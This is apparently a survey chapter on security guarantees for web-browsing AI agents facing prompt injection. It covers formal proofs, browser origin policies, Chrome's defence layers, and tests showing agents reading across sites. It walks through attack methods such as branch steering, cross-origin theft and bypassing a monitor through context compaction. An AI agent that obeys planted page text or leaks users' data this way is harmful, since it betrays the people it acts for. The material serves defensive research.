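A planner could browse one step at a time if it saw only the trustworthy parts of each page. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) replace reviews, comments and advertisements with placeholders. To get information from a hidden part, the agent queries a quarantined model, which can return only a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. On ten purpose-built websites, the agent solved about as many tasks as an undefended one, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On a copy of GitLab, a site for sharing code, some tasks required free text from a hidden part, and a user had to approve the text before the agent could read it.

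The guarantee depends on correct labels. A website's owner can supply them, and Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules for each site they labelled by hand. When a model inferred the labels from a page's structure, it found all the untrusted types of content on Reddit but missed about 7% of them on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab.

Iqbal (2026) notes in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that a single wrong label raised the attack success rate against this defence from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% for a defence that relied on prompting. Iqbal's own system, INTACT, records which party's code created each part of a page and shows the model one element at a time, so text in an advertisement can't influence what the agent does with the checkout button. INTACT also asks the user before it acts on anything from a third party. On 1,091 real pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of attacks got past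 INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner could at most produce a request for consent. Showing elements separately disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

Both systems depend on the website's owner being honest. If an attacker owns the travel blog that Alice's assistant finds, the attacker controls the whole page, including the parts these systems trust. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using their guarantee on a list of trusted sites and probabilistic defences elsewhere, where Alice would again depend on the model to resist the attack.

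### What an attacker can still change

Piet and colleagues distinguish control-flow hijacking, where an attacker makes an agent do something outside its task, from outcome manipulation, where the agent does the planned task but the attacker chooses the result. A fixed plan prevents hijacking but not manipulation.

The simplest manipulation corrupts a value. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. A planted calendar entry can't add another recipient, but it can rewrite the whole message. Restricting the reader to yes-or-no answers doesn't prevent this, because a hostile document can turn a no into a yes. If the agent chooses among several items, the attacker can make it pick the wrong one. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about all the items in parallel and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering.

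When the plan has branches, a false answer can also determine which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their demonstration, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. Most plans for browsing include a step to dismiss such banners, so the agent follows its plan, clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. The researchers tried two defences, comparing the screen with the page's code and using a second model to check the first, and found attacks that got past both.

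Branch steering could expose private data if a later step in the plan types Alice's details into whatever form is on the screen. CaMeL's policies are meant to stop such leaks, but they only work if the interpreter can determine where the data is going. It can do so from "send this email to this address" but not from "click here and type". Foerster and colleagues left the policies out of their tests for this reason.

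An attacker can also try to get the number from Alice herself. The reader's summary reaches her without passing through the planner, so a hostile page can plant advice in it to enter her account number on another site. If Alice follows the advice, the agent makes no tool call for the software to block. Willison warned about this kind of trick when he proposed the dual-LLM pattern.

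## What can be proved about an agent that reads untrusted pages?

CaMeL, FIDES and similar designs stop many thefts, but an attacker can still change some of the values, answers and branches that the agent uses. Proving such an agent safe requires first stating exactly what the attacker must not achieve. "No private information ever leaves" is too strict for an assistant that answers email. "The model never obeys a stranger" is also a poor test, because obeying a stranger is sometimes harmless. In 2026 researchers proposed and proved several statements that are more useful, in some cases using software to check every step of the proof.

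### Noninterference

The classical statement about secrecy is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. It compares two runs of a system that differ only in their secrets. If an outside observer sees the same thing in both, whatever the secrets are, the observer can't learn anything about them. Let s be the user's secrets, x the attacker's input, and A(s, x) everything the attacker sees the agent do. Then noninterference is the statement:

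*For every x and every two secrets s₁ and s₂, A(s₁, x) = A(s₂, x).*

This rules out leaks through a choice between harmless pages, which Schneider's monitors can't detect.

Noninterference also rules out useful work. Dongol gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers anyone's emailed meeting request with the times when the user is free. If an attacker asks Alice for a meeting, the reply depends on whether she is free on Tuesday, so A(s₁, x) and A(s₂, x) differ. To satisfy noninterference, the assistant could not let its reply to any correspondent depend on her calendar.

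### Declassification

A declassification policy allows named exceptions to noninterference. For the calendar assistant, the policy could let it send Alice's free times to anyone who requests a meeting, and nothing else. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, notes that researchers classify such policies by what information a system may release, who may release it, where and when. Each exception in Agent libOS works once, for one exact message from one sender to one recipient.

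The drawback is that someone has to write a policy for every task. Alice's assistant might need to give her passport number to an airline in the morning and her account number to a hotel in the afternoon. A general-purpose agent will also get requests its developer did not anticipate.

A general rule can replace some of these policies. *SPIDES* (2026), which applies information-flow control to browser agents, uses a rule called robust declassification for tools that only send data. The agent may send private data if no untrusted content has influenced the call, or if the data is going to an origin that is authorised to receive it. An attacker therefore can't choose what the agent reveals to an unauthorised site. But the first condition puts no limit on the destination, so the agent can still send private data anywhere by mistake. The rule also doesn't help the calendar assistant, because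 a stranger's email prompts every reply.

### A reference agent that never obeys

Dongol's alternative, relative security, needs no separate policy because it treats the task as the policy. It compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same runtime monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The reference agent still reads that content as data, so it can summarise an email or recognise a meeting request. The real agent is relatively secure if the reference agent also has every leak that the real agent has.

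A leak here means that some attacker input lets the attacker tell two secrets apart. If R(s, x) is what the attacker sees the reference agent do, the definition is roughly:

*If A(s₁, x) ≠ A(s₂, x) for some x, then R(s₁, x′) ≠ R(s₂, x′) for some x′.*

The two inputs x and x′ can be different. Two of Dongol's small example agents show why this matters.

In Meeting Reply, Alice has authorised her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker's email contains a planted instruction to send the calendar but doesn't request a meeting, and the model follows the instruction. The agent is still relatively secure against this attack, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar by asking for a meeting.

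In Reset Code, the assistant also holds a private reset code from another task, and the planted instruction is to include the code in its reply. No email could make the reference agent send the code, so the real agent is not relatively secure. A test that failed every agent whose model obeys a stranger would not distinguish these two cases.

Dongol and three co-authors introduced relative security for computer processors in 2024. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and runs them early. Attacks such as Spectre steal data through the traces that wrong guesses leave. For processors, the reference is the same program with its instructions run strictly in order.

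### The fence theorem

Dongol assumes the worst case, in which the attacker decides which text the model treats as an instruction and at which steps it obeys, so a proof doesn't depend on how well the model was trained. Under this assumption, marking untrusted text achieves nothing, because for any model that obeys an unmarked text, another possible model obeys the marked version, and the proof has to cover both.

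The theft of Alice's account number comes from Dongol's Leaky Summariser example. The reference agent shows Alice a summary and sends nothing, whatever the email contains. The real agent can follow the email's instructions and send the number out, so it isn't relatively secure. In Fenced Summariser, the monitor revokes the fetch tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The model can still try to fetch the attacker's address, but the monitor blocks the request, so the attacker sees nothing.

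The fence theorem extends this result to every plan, under these conditions:

- A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted content, and trusted code carries it out.
- Every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor.
- At the first untrusted read, the monitor revokes every tool that a planted instruction could call, and it never gives those tools back.
- Each planted instruction causes a single tool call, which may contain any secret in the agent's memory.
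- The moment at which the model obeys does not depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the messages that get out, but not their timing or the calls that the monitor refuses.

If these conditions hold, the agent is relatively secure whatever the attacker writes. The proof compares the real agent with the reference agent step by step. When the real agent makes an injected call, the reference agent waits. The monitor refuses the call, so the attacker sees no change, and both agents then take the next planned step. Every run of the real agent therefore matches a run of the reference agent with the same secrets, attacker input and messages.

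Dongol wrote the proofs, about 31,600 lines, with help from Anthropic's Claude Code. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified every step.

Dongol also proves that the reference agent's limits on disclosure apply to any relatively secure agent. If the reference agent reveals nothing beyond Alice's calendar, neither does the relatively secure agent. A developer can therefore work out what a task discloses without considering attacks. Fenced Summariser's plan sends nothing, so that agent satisfies full noninterference for the attacker in the theorem.

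The condition about single calls is necessary. Suppose the plan is to read an email and send its text back to the sender. The monitor then has to leave the sending tool available. If a planted instruction can overwrite the stored text with Alice's account number, the planned call will send the number, and there will be no extra call for the monitor to refuse. A fence prevents this only if the software also discards whatever the planted instruction writes to memory.

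If a browsing agent's tool for opening pages can also send data out in a URL, the condition about revoked tools requires the monitor to revoke it after the first untrusted page. The agent then can't open another page.

### Where the fence goes

In three of Dongol's examples, the plan itself calls a lock, which makes the monitor block all sending for the rest of the run. The examples differ in when the plan calls the lock.

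| Agent | Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early Fence | Lock before reading the email | Secure |
| Middle Fence | Read the email, lock, look up a secret | Can leak data already in memory |
| Late Fence | Read the email, look up a secret, lock | Can leak the secret |

In Middle Fence, the lock can come too late even though the agent hasn't yet looked up the secret. Agents often start with data from earlier work, and the planted instruction can send that data before the lock takes effect.

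An assistant that handles one email after another eventually needs its tools back. If the monitor restores them while an old email is still in the model's context, the model can later follow instructions in that email. Dongol's solution is to restore the tools only when a new session starts with an empty context. The proof for such a loop also assumes that the model eventually stops following planted instructions, because otherwise the plan would never advance.

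Clearing the context isn't enough if the agent has a long-term memory, since a page may have planted an instruction there. The monitor can treat the memory as untrusted content and revoke the tools again whenever the agent loads it. In *PerMIT* (2026), the model that acts instead sees only memories that the system has endorsed. The paper's machine-checked proof shows that the contents of the untrusted memory can't change what this model sees or does.

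### Approving a tool or an exact message

Approval lets an agent send something after it has read untrusted content, but an attacker can sometimes exploit that approval. In Dongol's Tool Approval, the assistant reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the monitor then allows one use of the sending tool. A planted instruction can make the assistant use that permission first to send her private data to the attacker. The monitor then blocks the reply that Alice approved.

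In Call Approval, Alice approves the exact text, and the monitor allows only that text. An injected call can get through only if its text is identical, so an attacker who sees only the content and order of messages learns nothing extra.

An attacker who can time the messages learns slightly more. Suppose the attacker plants an instruction to send a private value. If that value equals the approved reply, the injected call succeeds and the message arrives one step early. Otherwise, the reply arrives at its usual time. The attacker therefore learns whether the two are the same.

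### What relative security permits

A monitor that refuses every call makes any agent relatively secure, because neither the real agent nor the reference agent can then send anything. The definition compares two agents under the same monitor, so an agent can satisfy it even when the monitor has made both useless. Dongol recommends checking separately that the agent can still complete its tasks.

Stricter permissions can also make the result worse. Suppose an agent's plan includes sending a secret to the attacker, and a planted instruction makes the agent send the same secret by another route. The agent is relatively secure, since the attacker would have received the secret anyway. If the developer now blocks only the planned message, the real agent still leaks the secret but the reference agent doesn't, so the real agent is no longer relatively secure.

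Dongol's most serious warning is about secrets that an honest agent reveals one guess at a time. Suppose the reference agent lets each correspondent guess a four-digit PIN once and replies "right" or "wrong", but a planted instruction makes the real agent send the whole PIN.

An attacker could use the reference agent to tell any two PINs apart by guessing one of them, such as guessing 1234 to distinguish it from 5678. Every leak in the real agent is therefore also a leak in the reference agent, so the definition is satisfied. But a guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, while the planted instruction reveals the PIN every time.

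The definition allows this because x′ can differ for each pair of secrets. Dongol's stricter version, uniform relative security, requires a single x′ for each x, whatever the secrets are. If the guess is always 1234, the reference agent replies "wrong" for both 5678 and 9012. The real agent reveals which of the two is the PIN, so it fails this test. The proof of the fence theorem uses the same input for both agents, so a fenced agent passes the stricter test.

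Something similar happened in Tensor Trust, an online game in which each player writes a prompt telling a model to open an account only for someone with the right access code. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* describes a single 18-character input that opened 43 accounts protected by 36 different codes. The paper tests the definitions on a hypothetical version in which each account holds a private record. Relative security permits the theft of all 43 records, because someone with the right code could have opened any one of them honestly.

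The paper therefore introduces relative robustness, which requires that the reference agent be able to reproduce both a leak and the agent's actions in the same runs. The 18-character input fails this test because no single honest input opens two accounts with different codes. A simple repair is to have ordinary code, rather than the model, compare the access codes.

The same paper defines relative integrity for actions that leak nothing. Suppose Alice asks her agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If a planted instruction makes the agent pay twice, it violates relative integrity, because no invoice would make the reference agent pay twice. If the instruction only changes the payee to the attacker, it doesn't violate relative integrity, because the invoice could have named the attacker. The weakness is then in the plan, which pays whomever the invoice names.

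A rule that revokes the agent's payment tool when it reads the invoice would block the second payment, but also the first. A list of approved payees lets Alice pay her usual bills and stops payments to strangers, but a planted instruction could still make the agent pay someone on the list twice.

### Why the theorem doesn't cover most browsing

The fence theorem doesn't cover most browser agents because the model chooses each call as it goes. No planner could set the plan for Alice's hotel search before the agent reads the first page. Without a fixed plan there is no reference agent, so Dongol's definition doesn't apply.

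The theorem also does not cover websites whose content depends on the agent's query. In Dongol's model, a tool call returns only whether the monitor allowed it, and untrusted content arrives separately. But when an agent uses a search box on an attacker's site, the site receives the query, which may contain private data, and can tailor the page it returns.

An agent's choice of page can itself reveal a secret to whoever runs the server, as with the login code and the 1,024 pages. Dongol therefore advises that the monitor restrict what the agent reads as well as what it sends.

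The fence theorem doesn't cover leaks through side channels such as timing, or through the number of messages that get out. Suppose a planted instruction makes the agent request a permitted page if a digit is even and a forbidden one if it is odd. The monitor blocks the forbidden request, so the attacker can tell whether the digit is even or odd by whether a request arrives. The theorem doesn't count this as a leak because its attacker compares only runs in which the same number of messages gets out at each stage.

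Finally, the theorem assumes that nothing bypasses the monitor, so it doesn't apply to a browser that can load images or contact other sites on its own.

### A guarantee about probabilities

Garby and colleagues' theorem also covers agents without a fixed plan. It applies to every program in LLMbda, a small programming language they designed for agents, including programs in which a model writes new code and runs it during the task. Each value and each conversation with a model has a label for secrecy and trust. Once a secret enters a conversation, everything the model writes there counts as secret. A tool that sends data can check the label first and stop the program if the data is too secret to send.

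Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even when no secret has influenced them. Garby and colleagues therefore compare probabilities. Suppose an assistant opens its emails with "Hi" 70% of the time and "Hello" 30% of the time. If the percentages are the same for every possible account number, the greeting reveals nothing about the number. In general, for every public output o:

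*P(o | s₁) = P(o | s₂)*

This equation holds exactly for programs that always finish. But a program may stop early, for instance because a label check fails, and whether it does can depend on a secret. The theorem therefore requires only that there be some way to complete the unfinished runs that would make the two sets of probabilities identical.

The table shows the assistant with three possible account numbers.

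| Account number | "Hi" | "Hello" | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Second | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Third | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The first and second rows are compatible, because the unfinished 10% could have been "Hello". The first and third rows are incompatible, because a distribution at least as large as both would need 80% for "Hi" and 30% for "Hello", which adds up to 110%. The theorem rules out such a pair.

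Garby and colleagues also prove that the distance between two compatible distributions, measured as half the sum of the differences, is at most the average share of unfinished runs. For the first two rows, the distance equals that limit, (0% + 10%)/2 = 5%. A program that often stops early could therefore still leak some information, especially if an attacker can make it run repeatedly.

To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define an artificial way of running a program that skips every step that depends on a secret, so it gives the same probabilities for both secrets. They then show that these probabilities are at least as large as the real ones in both cases, so they are the common distribution that the definition requires. Lean, another program that checks proofs, verified the argument. The theorem is about the same software that runs the agent, so there is no separate implementation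 that might contain different mistakes.

This is a hard guarantee even though it is about probabilities, as in cryptography. It holds for every model, including one that follows every planted instruction, and doesn't depend on a measured attack success rate.

The language also has an override called endorsement, which lets a program treat untrusted data as trusted. Alice might need it to pay a bill whose details are in a file someone sent her. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement cannot weaken the protection of secrets, but it does weaken the protection against unwanted actions. Both successful attacks on their agent in AgentDojo's banking tests exploited this weakness. The user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

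Without endorsement, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed fewer tasks. With Qwen3.7-plus, its task success rate without attacks fell from 75% to 62.5%. The calendar assistant would instead need an override for secrecy. With that override, the theorem would still guarantee protection against untrusted influence, but not against leaks.

The banking tests took place in a simulated world written in LLMbda itself. Garby and colleagues list this as a limitation, because the theorem assumes that the program contains all its data sources and doesn't model general exchanges with outside tools. Developers also have to label each source correctly and put checks on every tool that could do harm. Applying the theorem to an agent on the live web would require a further argument that the agent's browser behaves like the tools in the proof.

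### Calculating an upper bound on risk

Some rules depend on facts that ordinary code can't determine for certain, such as whether a document contains personal information. A detector can only estimate the probability that it does. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that combines such estimates into an upper bound on the probability that an action breaks a rule. If the bound reaches a chosen threshold, the monitor blocks the action.

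In the main example, an employee asks an agent to remove sensitive data from one file, combine the result with a second file and send everything to an outside company. A detector gives a 90% probability that the first file contains sensitive data and a 20% probability that the second does. The tool that removes the data fails 10% of the time. Sensitive data gets out if the second file contains some, or if the first does and the tool fails.

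If these events were independent, the first file would cause a leak with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total risk would be:

0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272, or 27.2%.

But the tool might fail on exactly the kind of data that the first file contains. The probability of a leak from that file could then be as high as the smaller of 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.1. In the worst case, the two files would also never cause a leak on the same occasion, so the probabilities would add up:

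0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, or 30%.

With a threshold of 30%, a monitor that treated the three events as independent would let the agent send the file, while one that used the worst case would block it. The worst-case figure is sound however the events are related.

The exact worst case is hard to calculate for longer tasks because n uncertain yes-or-no facts have 2^n possible combinations, or about a trillion for 40 facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster method that tracks single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that its answer is never below the true worst case, though it may be above it.

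On two collections of agent tasks, the method averaged 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. At all three thresholds tested, it blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was too high, and at least 98% of its blocks were correct by the same standard. But the researchers generated the detectors' probabilities at random and left out the more complicated tasks, for which they couldn't calculate an exact answer. The results show that the method calculates risk accurately on small tasks, but they don't measure how often real agents leak data.

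The bound becomes less useful as a task gets longer. If an agent combines 50 files, each with a 2% chance of containing sensitive data, the worst-case risk is 50 × 2% = 100%. If the files were independent, the risk would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A monitor with no information about how the files are related has to use the higher figure and block the action.

The bound also depends on its input probabilities. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest that a security engineer estimate a tool's failure rate by testing it on examples with known answers. By the rule of three, 1,000 independent trials without a mistake would put a detector's failure rate below about 0.3%.

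They then assume that an attacker can't affect that rate. This could be true if the detector examines only trusted files, or if its makers have trained it to withstand the changes an attacker can make. They don't address whether either condition holds.

This is the hardest assumption to justify for an agent that reads hostile pages. Nasr and colleagues found that an adaptive attacker can defeat a defence whose measured failure rate was near zero. If an attacker can word a page so that the detector nearly always misses it, the monitor will still calculate a correct bound from the 0.3% it was given, but the real risk to Alice's account number could be close to 100%.

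## Do guarantees survive in a real browser?

The theorems about fenced and labelled agents assume that every request passes through the monitor and that every source has the right label. Both assumptions are hard to meet in a web browser, which loads text and code from many strangers while the user is logged in to services such as banking and email. Browsers had a deterministic guarantee before agents arrived, but an agent can undo it, and browser makers are now trying to rebuild it.

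### The same-origin policy

Since 1995, according to the University of Washington, browsers have followed a rule called the same-origin policy, which prevents one website from reading another's data. A page's origin consists of its scheme (such as https), host name and port number. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, write the origin of a page w as

o(w) = (scheme(w), host(w), port(w)).

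When a script on page k tries to read data that belongs to page s, the browser allows it only if o(k) = o(s). All three parts of the origin must match, so the http and https versions of a page have different origins. If Alice has her bank open in one tab and a hostile page in another, no script on the hostile page can read her balance. The hostile page could try to display the bank's page in a frame, but its scripts still couldn't read the frame's contents.

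If the browser's code is correct, this is a strict guarantee, because it covers every script an attacker could write. But it restricts only scripts. Alice can still copy her account number from her bank's page and paste it into a hotel's form, and the browser treats the transfer as her decision.

An agent can do the same copying without Alice. At each step, the software resends the model its history, including whatever the agent read on the bank's page, so the agent can type that information into the next site it visits. Text planted on that site then works like a script with access to every site in the history.

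Data can also cross between sites without an attacker. Wang and colleagues give the example of a page that displays another site in a frame. The user asks the agent to summarise the page and put the summary in a text box on that page. If the agent summarises everything it can see, it copies the framed site's data into the outer site. Wang and colleagues tested five AI browsers and six models, and found that data regularly crossed between origins both with and without an attack.

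### Seven AI browsers

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested how seven AI browsers and browser assistants treat the boundary between sites. They built test pages about a fictional person, also called Alice. The outer page contained the sentence "I like cats", and a framed page from another site contained "I like horses". They then asked each agent which animals Alice likes. An agent that included horses in its answer had read across the boundary.

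In late January and early February 2026, four of the seven did so: ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. All four could also type into web pages, so a successful prompt injection could have made any of them leak data from one site to another.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated the whole theft only on Atlas, with a simplified planted instruction. In one version, the outer page took text from a page framed inside it, and in the other, the framed page took text from the outer page. The second is more worrying because sites rarely let other sites frame pages that show private data, but a page with private data may well contain a framed advertisement.

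The models in the other three products refused to follow a simple planted instruction. Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't look for a stronger one because they were testing what each browser would allow if an attack on its model succeeded. Four in seven is therefore the share of products that lacked a barrier, not the share where a theft succeeded. In those four products, the separation between websites was no longer guaranteed and depended on how often prompt injection succeeded against the model.

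The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox did not read framed pages, even those from the same site as the outer page. Firefox was the most restrictive, giving its agent the text of the outer page only when the user clicked a button to summarise it. None of the three agents could fill in a form, so they couldn't have booked a hotel for Alice either.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner reported their findings to all seven vendors more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection. Anthropic, Perplexity and the makers of Firefox had not replied when the paper went to press. OpenAI's reason misses the paper's main point, that the boundary between sites shouldn't depend on whether anyone currently has a working injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that people avoid AI browsers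 for now.

Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reported that the security firm Zenity presented more than 20 security issues in AI browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. In one case, a page made Atlas message all of a user's WhatsApp contacts. According to CTech, some of the companies issued fixes, while others replied that the behaviour was intended.

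OpenAI had already announced that it would discontinue Atlas on 9 August and move its browsing agent to a Chrome extension and its desktop app. Moving to an extension doesn't solve the problem, since Claude for Chrome is also an extension and has the same problem.

### Putting the boundary back

Trail of Bits recommended in January 2026 that browser makers extend the same-origin policy to agents. Wang and colleagues built a version of this, called SOPGuard, for the open-source browser BrowserOS. It labels everything the agent reads with the origin of the page it came from. Any text the agent writes based on that data gets the same labels. Before the agent enters text in a page, ordinary code compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If they differ, the browser stops and asks the user.

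On Wang and colleagues' own benchmark, SOPGuard reduced the rate of violations to zero. It added 2% to 6% to the running time and did not measurably reduce the number of tasks the agent completed. However, a transfer that the user approves doesn't count as a violation. SOPGuard guarantees only that the browser will ask for approval, so the user still has to decide which transfers to approve.

An agent's choices can also reveal private information to a site. Suppose Alice's assistant sees that her bank balance is low, so it sorts hotels by price. This reveals something about her finances to the booking site, although the agent typed nothing from the bank's page. *AgentTell* (2026) introduces a 100-task benchmark for such leaks, which need no planted text and don't violate the same-origin policy. A check on what the agent types would miss them, just as a check on addresses misses what an agent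 reveals by choosing between harmless public pages.

### Chrome's mixed defence

Google published its own security design in December 2025, before it released auto browse, Chrome's agent feature. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a mix of deterministic and probabilistic layers. The table sorts the layers by what makes the decision.

| Layer | What it does | Type |
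|---|---|---|
| Alignment critic | A second Gemini model approves or rejects each action the agent proposes | Model judgement |
| Origin sets | Chrome limits which sites the agent can read and on which it can act | Deterministic enforcement of a model's judgement |
| Address check | Chrome restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones | Deterministic check |
| Confirmation before banking and medical sites | Chrome compares the site with a fixed list | Deterministic check |
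| Confirmation before purchases, messages and similar actions | The agent tries to recognise such a step and pause | Mainly model judgement |
| Injection classifier | A detector scans every page the agent sees and blocks actions based on hostile text | Model judgement |

The alignment critic is partly based on the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL. It receives a short description of the proposed action but not the web page, so an attacker can't plant text directly in its input. But the planner, which proposes the action, has read the page. If a planted instruction changes the address for Alice's hotel refund, the critic may receive only a description of an email about a refund, which is what Alice asked for.

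Of these layers, the origin sets are the closest to a same-origin policy for agents. For each task, Chrome keeps a set R of sites the agent may only read and a set W of sites where it may also click and type. The agent can take data only from sites in R or W, and can pass it only to sites in W. If a frame belongs to a site in neither set, Chrome doesn't show it to the model.

Brave's attack on Comet shows how this could help. The user had only asked for a summary of a Reddit post, so R would contain Reddit and W would be empty. The attack also needed to read the user's Perplexity account page, read their Gmail inbox and post on Reddit. Chrome would block all three actions even if the planted text completely controlled the planner.

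That refusal depends on the sets containing the right sites. The planner proposes sites, and a gating function decides which are relevant to the task. For a new site, the gating function is a variant of the alignment critic, which is a model. Progent, the monitor with a list of permitted tool calls, has the same structure. It can be guaranteed deterministically that the agent acts only on sites in W, but not that W contains only sites the task needs. The gating function doesn't read web pages, so an attacker would have to influence it through the planner's proposals.

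The origin sets also don't distinguish between parts of a site. If Alice asks the assistant to enter her account number in a hotel's refund form, the assistant must be able to read her bank's site and write to the hotel's. A planted instruction could then make it post the number in a public review on the hotel's site. The origin sets would allow this, though the critic or the classifier might stop it.

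### What Google has shipped since

Parker explained that Google wanted to see how Chrome's origin limits affected real tasks before tightening them, so the first version tracked only W, the sites where the agent may act. It did not limit the agent's reading in the same way, which fits Roesner and Kohlbrenner's finding, a few weeks later, that Gemini in Chrome read framed pages from other sites.

Google launched auto browse for paying subscribers in the United States in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips*. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the critic, the limit to relevant sites and human approval as the three main parts of auto browse's security. Companies can also apply their existing data loss prevention rules to agents in Chrome. Berschadski doesn't mention the read-only set.

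Chromium's published source code (2025) includes switches for checking with Google's server before the agent visits a new origin, and for hiding frames in the screenshots sent to the model. One switch turns on a trial mode in which Chrome requests a verdict on a new site but only logs the answer. The code doesn't show whether Google has turned these switches on for users, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the full design is in force.

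Google has added deterministic rules to its Gemini agent, which runs on Google's servers. The rules determine which addresses the agent can open or send information to. Google added them because "no detector catches every injection attempt", according to its *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*.

### Requests that bypass the monitor

A deterministic rule doesn't protect against code that bypasses it. Chrome's Gemini side panel has unusual powers, including access to local files and the ability to screenshot any website. The Hacker News' *New Chrome Vulnerability Let Malicious Extensions Escalate Privileges via Gemini Panel* (2026) describes a flaw that let a browser extension with ordinary permissions run its own code inside that panel. An attacker had to persuade the user to install the extension, but didn't need to fool a model. A researcher at Palo Alto Networks reported the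 flaw in November 2025, and Google fixed it in early January.

More powerful tools make it harder to check everything an agent does. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Claude for Chrome could write scripts and run them inside any page, including pages from other sites embedded in frames. A monitor that checks clicks and typing would also have to work out what each of those scripts does.

### Wrong labels and shared sites

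Labels fail if they are wrong from the start. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES trusts data that a developer forgets to label. Most systems also trust whatever the user types, although an attacker can trick a user into pasting in hostile text. In both cases the software tracks the wrong label correctly, and the monitor allows an action it should have blocked.

A label for a whole tool or website can be wrong for some of the content that the tool or site returns. Google warns about this in its guidance on WebMCP, a system that lets websites offer named tools to agents. According to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, even a trusted tool can return planted instructions if its results include comments, reviews or forum posts.

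Origin checks, like lists of approved sites, are weaker on sites where many people post. If an agent reads Alice's private messages on Reddit and pastes them into a public Reddit comment, the origins match, so SOPGuard doesn't ask for her approval. The same-origin policy dates from a time when it made sense to treat a website as one party. It still works against scripts because a well-built site doesn't let visitors add them, but visitors can add text that an agent may obey.

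### An attack on the model that writes the rules

Narisetty and colleagues used an adaptive attack to try to make the model that writes Progent's list of permitted calls include a harmful one. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on the first eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments, paired each task with every attack goal for that environment, and ran the experiment three times.

| Environment | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack: no defence | Progent, standard attack |
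|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one because the wording meant to reassure the list-writing model also made the attack less persuasive to the agent. The low figure may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. They didn't try a computer-optimised attack or one that used only permitted calls.

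With Progent's protection, the agent also completed about half as many office tasks and fewer than half as many messaging tasks in this test, and each task took roughly 15 times as many model calls.

### When the agent summarises its own history

Another group got past the same monitor without attacking its checks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text. When an agent's history approaches the limit, the software has a model summarise the earlier steps and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each time, the software inserted the summary into the conversation as a message from the user.

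Compacting an agent's conversation into a summary can undermine any monitor that works out the agent's permissions from the user's latest message. In Fei and colleagues' example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and one of the transactions contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent, one such monitor, blocks the payment because a question about spending doesn't call for one. The summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as a new request and permits exactly one payment, to the attacker. Across 100 combinations of task and attack, 31 attacks succeeded after compaction with Progent, compared with 33 without any defence.

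Progent's developers set it to write its list of permissions once per session, so a later summary can't replace the list. But the permissions then don't change when the user asks for something new. In sessions with two requests and no attack, the agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 cases with a fixed list, and in 41 of 60 when Progent wrote a new list for each request. Fei and colleagues used the second arrangement, which is more useful but which compaction breaks.

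Recent models nearly always flag a planted instruction when they summarise it, but they rarely flag a false fact. In another test, the user gave the landlord's account number, and an attacker's notice gave a different one as plain information. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions based on the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, while permissions based on the user's own words allowed none.

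Fei and colleagues prove that no summary or filter can fully solve this if it has only the text to go on. Let p_L be the probability that the monitor allows a payment to an account from a legitimate notice, and p_A the probability for a forged one. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

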